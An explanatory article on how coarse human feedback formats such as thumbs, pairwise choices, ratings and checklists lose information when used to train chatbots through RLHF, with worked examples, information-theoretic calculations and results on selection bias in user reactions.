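# Resolution of feedback signals and the fidelity of learned human preferences

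## What is the resolution of a feedback signal?

The resolution of a feedback signal is how finely its format can distinguish between different judgements. AI companies train their chatbots partly on people's reactions to what the chatbots write. These reactions come in simple formats, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a choice between two responses, a score out of five, or a checklist. The judgement behind a reaction is usually finer than the format can record. For example, someone may think one answer is excellent and another adequate, but press thumbs-up for both.

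Engineers use "resolution" in much the same way for instruments. The entry *4.14 resolution* in the vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as the smallest change in the measured quantity that causes a perceptible change in the reading. The standards body ASTM (2022) gives the example of a ruler marked in tenths of an inch, which is too coarse to distinguish the lengths of two objects that differ by less than a tenth. Unlike the marks on a ruler, the boundaries between feedback categories are often unevenly spaced, so their position matters as well as their number.

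### From a judgement to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's reactions into model behaviour. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by having it imitate good examples. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this pattern in 2022, with about 10,000 instruction examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and a final stage on 31,000 prompts. Developers now combine RLHF with training on tasks that a program can check, such as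 mathematics, and some train a set of specialist models and merge their skills into one. They still use preferences for questions that have no single right answer.

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows that the interfaces for turning a judgement into a label vary widely. Demos from the research institute Ai2 collect a single up-or-down vote, the public comparison site Chatbot Arena shows a pair of answers with a tie button, and Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these ratings to pairs of one chosen and one rejected response before training, which removes most of that variety.

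The labels then train the reward model, usually through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

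Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt therefore leaves every predicted choice the same, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. A reward of 7 is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

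To fit the rewards, developers minimise the average of the following loss over all recorded pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. The annotator's answer determines only which response is $y_c$ and which is $y_r$. An annotator who found the chosen response slightly better therefore contributes the same term as one who found the rejected response dangerous. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the separate reward model and apply a loss of this form to the language model.

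In the last step the reward model trains the language model. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, treated as a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its starting point, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. Zhao proves that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In practice, training only approximates this solution, but the solution shows that the size of a reward gap matters because the reward is in an exponent.

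### Four responses, four formats

Statisticians describe the judgement behind a person's answer as a latent utility, an unobserved number for how much that person values a response. This is a generous assumption. Lambert points out that preferences drift over time, depend on framing, and mix helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, all of which a single number has to represent. The assumption is still useful because it defines the quantity that coarse answers approximate.

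A format with ordered categories divides the latent scale at thresholds, the points where a person's answer changes from one category to the next. Replacing a continuous quantity with one of a few values is called quantization. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) worked with simulated robots and vehicles, where the true reward is known, and produced ratings from 1 to 10 by dividing the range of total rewards into ten bins of equal width. With real judges, researchers must estimate the thresholds from the answers. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this for language models that label comments, using a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that places the comments, the thresholds and each judge's severity on a single scale. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to comparisons. It learns thresholds on the difference between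 two rewards, and these separate one level of preference from the next.

A small example shows what quantization does. A prompt asks how to treat a minor burn, and four responses, A to D, have latent utilities of 0.30, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge makes no mistakes. She gives a thumbs-up at 0.5 or above, and her five-point rating changes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The checklist has five criteria: the response addresses the question, is accurate, gives concrete steps, warns when to see a doctor, and stays under 150 words. A addresses the question and is short. B is accurate and gives steps, but is long. C has the same merits as B and is short. D is also long, but only D includes the warning.

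| Response | Latent utility | Thumb | Pairwise wins | Five-point rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | down | 0 of 3 | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| B | 0.62 | up | 1 of 3 | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| C | 0.71 | up | 2 of 3 | 4 | 4 of 5 |
| D | 0.95 | up | 3 of 3 | 5 | 4 of 5 |

The thumb separates A from B, C and D but does not distinguish among those three. It misses the gap of 0.33 between B and D, yet registers the slightly smaller gap of 0.32 between A and B because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. JCGM's *4.16 discrimination threshold* defines a discrimination threshold as the largest change in a quantity that causes no detectable change in the reading. For this thumb it is almost 0.5, although a change of 0.02 from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the label.

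Pairwise choices keep the whole order, provided the judge compares all six pairs. What vanishes is size. D's lead of 0.65 over A and C's lead of 0.09 over B each become one win. (If judges waver, repeated choices can still reveal size, because close calls split more evenly.)

The rating gives B and C the same label. It also distorts the remaining gaps, turning the 0.32 between A and B into two points and the 0.33 between B and D into one. Moving the thresholds to 0.25, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.9 gives the ratings 2, 3, 4 and 5. The format still has five categories, and now no two responses share a label, but the equal one-point steps represent gaps of 0.32, 0.09 and 0.24.

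The checklist gets a different pair wrong. B and C differ by one box although their utilities are close, and C and D tie although D is much better. The individual boxes distinguish C from D, since C lacks the warning and D is too long, but adding up the ticks removes that distinction.

### Lost information, distortion and random error

In all of these cases the format loses information because it gives two different values, or two different gaps, the same label. The judge made no mistake, and asking her again would not help. We would learn no more about how B and C compare from a hundred thumbs-up each than from one each.

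Distortion is a separate fault, in which labels are skewed in a consistent direction. Suppose the judge favors long answers, and this adds 0.15 to her view of B. She then places B at 0.77, above C at 0.71, and prefers B every time. This corresponds to JCGM's definition of systematic measurement error, which stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. A correction can remove it, but only if someone knows it is there. Miscalibration between raters is also a form of distortion. A strict rater with a thumb threshold of 0.65 gives B a thumbs-down at its original 0.62, so a training set that mixes strict and lenient raters contains differences unrelated to the responses.

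Random error varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next. JCGM treats its average over many repetitions as zero, which is why repetition helps. Suppose each of the judge's impressions is normally distributed around the true utility with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then wrongly prefers B to C about 26% of the time, and the majority of a hundred such judges will almost certainly pick C. If all of them also share the bias toward length, each prefers B about 66% of the time, and a larger panel is more likely to produce a majority for B.

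Simulations do not always reproduce this kind of error accurately. In an early experiment, Christiano and colleagues (2017) flipped 10% of preference labels at random, regardless of how much better one option was. Metz and colleagues instead added noise to the underlying rewards, which seems closer to how people err because most of the wrong labels fell on pairs of similar quality.

Reliability expresses the balance between real differences and error in one number. It is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences:

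$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

where $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_E^2$ the variance of the error. The four utilities have a variance of 0.054. If the judge scores them on a fine scale with an error of 0.1, and so an error variance of 0.01, the reliability is 0.84. With only B and C to score, the same judge, no more careless than before, has a reliability of 0.17, because so little real difference is left to detect. A reliability figure therefore belongs to a set of responses as much as to a judge.

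High reliability does not imply high resolution. A judge who always gives the same response the same thumbs-up or thumbs-down has no random error but still uses only two labels. High reliability also does not rule out distortion, because researchers usually estimate reliability from how well repeated scores agree, and a consistent preference for longer responses makes scores agree very well.

### Which arithmetic the labels permit

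People have long disputed whether an average of ratings means anything. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and could not agree on what measurement was. The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds. Measurement is assigning numerals to things by a rule, and the rule determines which relabellings leave the scale intact. Length, for example, works equally well in inches or centimetres. Stevens derived the principle, as worded in *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), that we should use only statistics that are invariant to changes between legitimate representations. Each row of the table below also permits everything in the rows above it.

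| Scale | Relabelling that leaves it intact | Arithmetic it permits | Example from feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one swap of labels | counting cases, finding the most common class | type of complaint, such as "wrong fact" or "rude tone" |
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | greater or less, medians, percentiles | a score out of five |
| Interval | multiplying by a positive constant and adding another | comparing differences, means, standard deviations | Bradley-Terry rewards for one prompt, if the model fits |
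| Ratio | multiplying by a positive constant | division, as in "twice as much" | money a person would pay for a better response |

The four responses show how averaging ratings can mislead. One policy answers with B or C at even odds, and another with A or D. On the five-point rating, the first policy averages 4 and the second 3.5. If the top category is labeled 8 instead of 5, the second policy averages 5 and wins, even though the new labels keep the same order and are therefore just as valid on an ordinal scale. Checklists can mislead in a subtler way. Counts are on a ratio scale, so D's four ticks are exactly twice A's two, but D is not necessarily twice as good.

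Stevens granted averages of ordinal scores "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because they often lead to useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. He also revised his own classification. His 1946 table lists rank-order correlation under interval scales, while a 1959 version given in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* lists it under ordinal ones. Statisticians have objected to the whole scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that its users ignore the classical criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. For feedback, the useful part is Stevens' warning, because researchers can check how unequal the steps are. Metz and colleagues trained on their simulated ratings with a squared-error loss, which treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. The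 steps were equal in their data because they had cut the bins to equal width, but the steps in human ratings are not guaranteed to be.

### Three tests of fidelity

Whether a format is good enough depends on what the training needs from it, and three requirements are worth keeping apart.

A format passes the order test if the rewards learned from it rank responses in the same order as people's latent utilities. This is the weakest requirement, and plain choices do well on it. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) analyzes HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several annotators gave a choice, a score and written comments on each pair of responses. One annotator's choice carried most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and the scores and comments added little. Because the analysis only tested how well the feedback predicted a choice, this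 result applies only to order.

The size test requires that, among the responses to one prompt, gaps in reward be proportional to gaps in utility. In the same dataset, the written comments carried about 0.89 bits of information about how strongly an annotator preferred the winner, beyond what the choice itself revealed. Shuffling the comments reduced this to roughly zero. Annotators evidently had views about strength that their choices alone did not convey.

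Zhao's formula shows how a feedback signal that fails the size test affects a chatbot. Suppose the four responses to the burn question are equally likely before training and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the true utilities as rewards, the trained model answers with D 89% of the time, C 8% and B 3%. With evenly spaced rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which preserve the order, D rises to 96% and B falls to about 0.1%. With thumbs as rewards, 1 for up and 0 for down, the model gives B, C and D a third of the time each, so the response with the warning is no more likely than the other two.

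The trade-off test concerns several prompts at once, because training changes one model that has to answer all of them, and improving it on one prompt can make it worse on another. A format passes if it leads to the policy that people would prefer overall. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a critical medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units of utility. Model B is slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 units each. B wins on two of the three prompts, although A's improvement is worth 100 units and B's are worth 0.4 in total.

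Such trade-offs seem to occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 held-out examples during a DPO run and found that the average fell, but 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. A higher loss does not necessarily mean that people would like the response less, but it does show that training trades worse performance on some prompts for better performance on others.

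A signal can pass the first two tests on every prompt and still fail the third, the trade-off test. Adding a constant to all the rewards on one prompt doesn't affect how policies compare, because every policy has to answer that prompt and gets the same bonus. Multiplying those rewards by ten preserves the order of the responses and the proportions between the gaps, but it makes that prompt count ten times as much against all the others. Whitfill and Slocum object that on ordinary rating scales a 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times less good than a 5 out of 5. The trade-off test requires less, only that one step on the scale be worth the same at the bottom as at the top, and the same on a question about burns as on a request for a poem.

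## How much information is lost when a judgement is put into a few categories?

The obvious way to measure the loss is to count bits. One bit is the information in a yes/no answer when both answers are equally likely, so a thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most one bit, and a five-point rating carries at most about 2.3. An exact position on a continuous scale would take infinitely many bits to record, so by this count both formats lose almost all of the information.

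Counting the bits lost greatly overstates the damage, because developers want to know how good a response is, and most of the bits in an exact position are irrelevant to that. Suppose a judge scores responses to two decimal places but reports only whether the last digit is odd. Her report carries one bit but almost no information about quality. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down with a well-placed cutoff also carries one bit, but it can preserve 64% of what her exact score would contribute to an estimate of quality.

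The value of a bit also depends on what people want to estimate. *Lower Bounds for Learning Distributions under Communication Constraints via Fisher Information* (Barnes, Han and Özgür, 2019) gives upper limits on how much useful information a $k$-bit description can hold. The limit grows in proportion to $k$ for the mean of a normal distribution (the bell curve) in many dimensions, but in proportion to $2^k$ for the probabilities of many separate outcomes, where one more bit can double it.

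### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely an observation allows us to estimate an unknown quantity. Let $\theta$ be the latent utility of a response and $P(i;\theta)$ the probability that a judge gives answer $i$. If a small change in $\theta$ would change these probabilities a lot, her answer reveals much about $\theta$. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, give the formula for any set of categories:

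$$I(\theta) = \sum_i P(i;\theta)\left[\frac{\partial \log P(i;\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right]^2 .$$

The bracketed term is the answer's sensitivity to $\theta$. (Statisticians call it the score, which could be mistaken here for a rating.) With $N$ independent answers, no unbiased estimate of $\theta$ can have a variance below $1/(N\,I)$, and good estimates approach this limit as $N$ grows. A format that preserves half the information therefore needs twice as many answers for the same precision.

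Assume that the judge's impression $X$ of a response is normally distributed around $\theta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If she could report $X$ exactly, her report would have a Fisher information of $1/\sigma^2$. The percentages below are shares of this baseline, so they measure the loss from the format separately from the judge's own error.

### A single cut

Suppose she presses thumbs-up when $X$ exceeds a threshold $t$. Let $z = (\theta - t)/\sigma$ be the distance from the threshold to the utility in standard deviations, $\phi$ the density of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability. The chance of a thumbs-up is $p = \Phi(z)$. It rises with $\theta$ at the rate $\phi(z)/\sigma$, while the chance of a thumbs-down falls at the same rate, so

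$$I = \frac{\phi(z)^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}\right) = \frac{\phi(z)^2}{\sigma^2\,p(1-p)} .$$

When the threshold is exactly at the mean, $\phi(0)^2 = 1/(2\pi)$ and $p(1-p) = 1/4$. The information is then $2/(\pi\sigma^2)$, which is 2/π or about 64% of the baseline. It takes about 157 thumbs to match 100 exact scores. The share falls quickly as the threshold moves away from the mean:

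| Distance from threshold to mean | More common answer | Information kept | Thumbs needed to match one exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 63.7% | 1.6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 84% | 43.9% | 2.3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 97.7% | 13.1% | 7.6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.9% | 1.5% | 69 |

In the burn example, the thumb's threshold was 0.5 and the wavering judge had a standard deviation of 0.1. Her thumb rating keeps 37% of the information about response B, whose utility is 0.62, and 11% about C, at 0.71. For D, the excellent response that matters most, with a utility of 0.95, it keeps less than 0.01%, so it would take about 13,000 thumb ratings to match the information in one exact score.

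*Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (2017) proves that no yes/no question about a normally distributed impression preserves more than 2/π of the information about its mean. This limit applies even to unusual questions, such as whether the impression is either terrible or fairly good, and to questions that depend on earlier answers.

The 64% figure assumes a normal distribution. *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements* (2019) extends the result to a wider family of symmetric, single-peaked distributions, for which a cut at the center is still the best yes/no question, but the share of information it preserves varies with the shape. For a logistic distribution, which has slightly heavier tails than the normal, the share is 75%. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak, Cabral Farias and Brossier point out that a central cut loses nothing. The best estimate of the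 center then depends only on how many impressions fall on each side of it.

The share of information preserved also depends on what we want to estimate about the judgements. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026), which derives the same 2/π for physical measurements, shows that a central cut preserves no information about their spread. Widening the curve symmetrically still leaves half of it on each side. An even split between thumbs up and thumbs down could come from raters who all find a response borderline, or from a mix of raters who love it and raters who hate it.

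A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also combines all of a response's qualities into one rating. Suppose the judge forms ten independent and equally precise impressions, of accuracy, tone and so on, and gives a thumbs-up when their sum is above average. Her rating keeps 64% of the information about the sum, but only 6.4% of the information about each quality.

### More than two categories

For normal impressions, a simple rule gives the information that any set of categories preserves. Cabral Farias and Brossier show that the loss equals the average squared gap between the sensitivity of the exact impression and the sensitivity of its category. For a normal distribution, the exact sensitivity is $(X-\theta)/\sigma^2$, which is proportional to the distance from the mean. Barnes and colleagues show that a category's sensitivity is the average of the sensitivities inside it. The gap is therefore proportional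 to the difference between an impression and the average impression in its category, which is the quantization error. If $D$ is the mean squared quantization error in units of $\sigma^2$, then

$$I = \frac{1-D}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{share kept} = 1-D .$$

This holds for any boundaries, as long as each category is represented by its average. The boundaries that minimize the error therefore also preserve the most information.

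Engineers found those boundaries while working out how to transmit signals with a limited number of levels. Lloyd (1982), in *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*, a work he first presented in 1957, derived two conditions. Each level must be the average of the signals in its category, and each boundary must lie halfway between neighboring levels. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, solved the same conditions by computer for up to 36 categories. His errors give the following shares:

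| Categories | Best boundaries, in standard deviations from the mean | Squared error $D$ | Information kept | Average bits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.3634 | 63.7% | 1.00 |
| 3 | ±0.61 | 0.1902 | 81.0% | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0, ±0.98 | 0.1175 | 88.3% | 1.91 |
| 5 | ±0.38, ±1.24 | 0.0799 | 92.0% | 2.20 |
| 8 | 0, ±0.50, ±1.05, ±1.75 | 0.0345 | 96.5% | 2.83 |

We can check these shares without $D$. The average of a standard normal variable between $a$ and $b$ is $(\phi(a)-\phi(b))/(\Phi(b)-\Phi(a))$, a formula that *PolarQuant* (2026) uses to compress the weights of language models. With three categories, each outer category contains 27.03% of impressions and averages ±1.224, while the middle one averages zero. Weighting the squared averages by their probabilities gives 2 × 0.2703 × 1.224², or 0.810, which agrees with 1 − 0.1902. The same calculation gives 0.637, 0.883, 0.920 and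 0.965 for the other rows. Lloyd's tables also agree with Max's for two, four and eight categories.

Going from two categories to four preserves another 25 percentage points of the variance, and going from four to eight preserves only 8 more. Lloyd found that the error approaches $2.72/K^2$ for a large number of categories $K$, so doubling $K$ eventually cuts the error to a quarter. Spacing the levels evenly, at the best width, raises Max's errors for four, five and eight categories by less than 0.003.

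The location of the boundaries is the bigger problem. The boundaries in the table suit one response, because they surround its mean at distances that match the judge's noise. Cabral Farias and Brossier propose adaptive algorithms that move the boundaries as the estimate improves, but an ordinary rating form uses the same boundaries for every response.

A scale loses precision where it has too few thresholds, as a mental health questionnaire shows. Respondents report how often they have each symptom on a five-point scale, and clinicians usually merge the top three answers before adding up the points. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* (van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues, 2019) compared both versions in about 1,000 patients. Merging raised the standard error by 0.10 to 0.25 for people with medium or high distress, on a scale whose standard deviation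 is about 1. Yet correlations with related questionnaires and outcomes fell by less than 0.02. So an overall correlation can barely change even when the format loses precision in one part of the range. For feedback on chatbots, developers probably need precision most at the top of the range, since good models mostly produce good responses.

### A choice between two responses

The same formula applies to pairwise choices. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of choosing the first response is $p = \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in rewards and $\sigma(\cdot)$ now stands for the logistic function. This chance changes with $\Delta$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so

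$$I(\Delta) = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p} + \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{1-p} = p(1-p).$$

The information is largest when the two responses are equally good and nearly zero when one is much better. (Test designers use the same quantity to choose questions that are neither too easy nor too hard.)

| Difference in rewards | Chance of choosing the better response | Information per choice | Choices needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
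|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 553 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 3,760 |

A choice between two responses also reduces a continuous judgement to two categories. The model is equivalent to a judge who perceives the difference between the responses with logistic noise and reports only its sign. If she reported the perceived difference exactly, the information would be 1/3. A choice therefore keeps 75% of the information when the responses are equally good, and about 14% when the true difference is 3.

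These numbers concern the size of the difference between two responses, not which one is better. At a difference of 3, the majority of three choices favors the better response 99% of the time. At a difference of 0.2, the majority is right only 57% of the time, even though each choice is very informative about the size of the difference. A developer can therefore stop collecting choices early on pairs with a large difference if the goal is to pass the order test, but passing the size test requires more choices.

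### Category width and the judge's own noise

How narrow should categories be? Suppose they all have width $w$. If impressions spread evenly within a category, their variance around its midpoint is $w^2/12$. Treating this as extra random error gives

$$I \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2 + w^2/12}, \qquad \text{share kept} \approx \frac{1}{1 + w^2/(12\sigma^2)} .$$

Categories as wide as the judge's standard deviation keep about 92% of the information, so narrower ones can add at most 8 percentage points. For our judge, whose standard deviation is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, five equal categories keep 75% of the information in her impression and ten keep 92%. If her standard deviation were 0.2, the same change would raise the share only from 92% to 98%. She would lose less to coarse categories only because her impression would hold less information to begin with. She would still be a worse judge,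 because her total error variance on the five-point scale would be 0.043 instead of 0.013.

Real ratings show a similar levelling-off. In *How continuous is continuous enough?*, Yang, Sung and Chou (2026) found that gains in reliability slowed at about seven or eight options. But the calculation implies no universal number, because the categories have to cover the whole range of quality, and each should be about as wide as the judge's noise. If the responses span 30 standard deviations of that noise, about 30 categories are needed. This may explain a crowdsourcing result from Nordio, Tarable and colleagues (2015), who simulated workers scoring a large collection of items to find the best one. In *Selecting the top-quality item through crowd scoring*, they argue that three or five levels make items of similar quality indistinguishable, and report that a few tens of well-chosen levels work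 nearly as well as unrounded scores.

The approximation fails when the judge is very consistent. Moschitta, Schoukens and Carbone (2018), in *Information and Statistical Efficiency When Quantizing Noisy DC Values*, compared it with the exact Fisher information of a rounded noisy value. They found that the approximation works well when the noise's standard deviation is more than about a third of the category width. Below that, the information depends on where the true value lies. If our judge's standard deviation were 0.03 on the five-point scale, the approximation would put the share of information kept at 21% for every response. The exact share is 64% for a response on a boundary and 1% for one in the middle of a category. As the noise approaches zero, the information vanishes everywhere except exactly on the boundaries, which is why a hundred thumbs from a judge who never wavered gave no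 more information than one. Moschitta and colleagues note that when the noise is this small, adding noise on purpose, or dithering, can increase the information.

It also fails at the ends of a scale, because the top category has no upper boundary. Response D, at 0.95, is well above the last threshold, 0.8. With noise of 0.1, the five-point rating keeps 27% of the information about D, compared with 75% for a response near the middle.

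### What psychologists learned from splitting scores in two

Psychologists lost information in the same way when they split continuous scores, such as measures of anxiety, into "high" and "low". The bell curve here describes real differences between people, or between responses, instead of one judge's noise, but the arithmetic is the same. Replacing each score with its category's average preserves a share $1-D$ of the variance, so the split score can explain only that share of what the original explained.

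In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated the effect of splitting one of two normally distributed variables into two categories. A split at the mean reduces the variance it explains in the other variable to 0.637 times the original amount. Splits 0.5, 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the mean reduce it to 0.581, 0.439 and 0.269 times the original. With 80 people and a true correlation of 0.30, a standard significance test detects the relationship 78% of the time using the original scores, but 57% of the time after a split at the mean. Using the original scores, researchers could achieve that lower rate with only 50 people. Cohen expected the fractions of variance retained to be 1% to 15% higher in real data, which are never exactly normal.

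A common defense is that a crude label is at least more reliable, because we can trust a rough measure to distinguish high from low even if we can't trust its exact values. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, tested this by simulating 10,000 people at each of several levels of reliability and splitting their scores at the median. Reliability fell at every level. Later papers, including that of Yang and colleagues, quote a fall from 0.80 to 0.50, but the result depends on what the split score is supposed to measure:

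| What the split score should measure | Reliability after the split, from 0.80 |
|---|---|
| The person's original true score | 0.51 |
| Whether the true score is above the cut | 0.50 |
| How often the person would score above the cut if measured repeatedly | 0.60 |

For feedback, the relevant figure is 0.51 if thumbs ratings are supposed to track latent utility, and 0.60 if the question is whether repeated ratings would agree. The last definition has a simple formula, although MacCallum and colleagues suspected it did not. It follows from their own rule for splitting two variables, which says that if two normal variables have a correlation of $r$, splitting both at the mean changes it to $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$. Two measurements with a reliability of 0.80 have a correlation of 0.80, so the formula gives 0.59, close to the simulated value.

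Small samples can hide the loss. In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues with a true correlation of 0.30 and 50 people per sample, splitting a variable in two raised the observed correlation in 24% of samples by chance. A small pilot study in which thumbs predict an outcome better than ratings do is therefore weak evidence that thumbs are the better measure. MacCallum and colleagues accept splitting in rare cases, for example when separate analyses show that people form two distinct groups. Whether a program runs or crashes is a natural division of this kind, but most judgements of quality don't fall into two distinct groups.

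Splitting can also make an effect appear where none exists. In one of their examples, an outcome correlated 0.70 with one variable and 0.35 with another, and the two variables correlated 0.50 with each other. With the full scores, the second variable added nothing to the prediction. After the researchers split both variables, it appeared to have a significant effect of its own. Something similar could happen in a test for length bias. Suppose longer responses tend to be better, and a researcher tries to hold quality constant by comparing only responses that received a thumbs-up. The longer ones in that group will still be better on average, so raters may seem to reward length even if they care only about quality.

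## What do thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals record?

Two decisions lie behind every thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A person judges whether the response was good enough, and also decides whether to click at all. If $u$ is the latent utility of the response and $t$ the person's threshold, the company sees one of three outcomes:

| What the company sees | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | $u$ was at or above $t$, and the person reacted |
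| Thumbs-down | $u$ was below $t$, and the person reacted |
| Nothing | The person did not react, whatever they thought |

The calculations so far assumed that every judge answers and that we know her threshold. With the public, neither is true.

### Unequal thresholds

Differences between people's thresholds for a thumbs-up cause distortion when strict and lenient people see different kinds of response. Suppose all the responses in a dataset are equally good, but strict users give every one a thumbs-down and lenient users give every one a thumbs-up. Suppose also that strict users tend to ask for short answers, so 80% of short answers go to strict users and 80% of long ones go to lenient users. Short answers then get a thumbs-up 20% of the time and long ones 80% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels learns to score long answers higher. Collecting more labels the same way would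 not correct this bias, because it would only make the estimates of 20% and 80% more precise.

A pairwise choice avoids this problem because the same person judges both responses, so her threshold cancels out. Thresholds that vary independently of the responses do much less harm and can even help, as a later section on randomization explains.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes a similar problem with the character chatbots that Meta runs on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognizing the activity, without learning to judge the response.

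### Selective reacting

Suppose 1,000 people each receive one response, and the company gets 20 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down. Let $q$ be the share of people who are satisfied, and let $r_+$ and $r_-$ be the rates at which satisfied and dissatisfied people react. Then

$$1000\,q\,r_+ = 20, \qquad 1000\,(1-q)\,r_- = 40 .$$

These are two equations with three unknowns, so many different situations fit the same counts:

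| Satisfied people | Share of them who react | Share of dissatisfied people who react |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 6% | 6% |
| 50% | 4% | 8% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 20% |

With ten times as many people, both counts would be about ten times as large, and all three explanations would still fit.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on responses that GPT-4 had already scored, so they knew that 62% were good. In their main simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to react as satisfied ones, depending on the topic, and only 26% of the resulting thumbs were positive. Weighting each topic by its true share of the traffic raised the estimated share of good responses to just 36%, because this corrects for some topics attracting more reactions but not for dissatisfied users reacting more often.

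They came closer by adding assumptions about how often satisfied users react and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. The estimate rose to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. But when they simulated users whose satisfaction did not affect whether they reacted, the same assumptions produced an error of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the plain average.

Morandi and Viswanathan write that operators can read the necessary numbers off any feedback channel, but this seems wrong for the more important number. The channel shows two thumbs-down for every thumbs-up in all three rows of the table above, although dissatisfied people are 1, 2 or 8 times as likely as satisfied people to react, depending on the row. To tell the rows apart, a company needs another kind of data. If it asked 400 randomly chosen users whether they were satisfied and nearly all answered, it would know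 the satisfied share to within about 5 percentage points.

Trends in ratings are also hard to interpret because users choose which conversations to rate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with the chatbot Claude for signs that people were handing their judgement over to the AI. These signs became more common over time, especially around June 2025, but the study could not determine why. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed. Complaints about basic mistakes may also become rarer as models make fewer of them, so that other kinds of conversation make up a larger share of the ratings.

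### Silence is not a thumbs-down

Some signals have no negative version. A user can copy a response or give it a heart, but someone who does neither may still have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the observed signal as a product:

$$Y = Y^{*} \cdot T .$$

Here $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the response, $T$ is 1 if the user was inclined to act on it, and $Y$ is 1 only if both are. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in a casual chat. Treating inaction as dislike therefore penalizes casual chat in particular.

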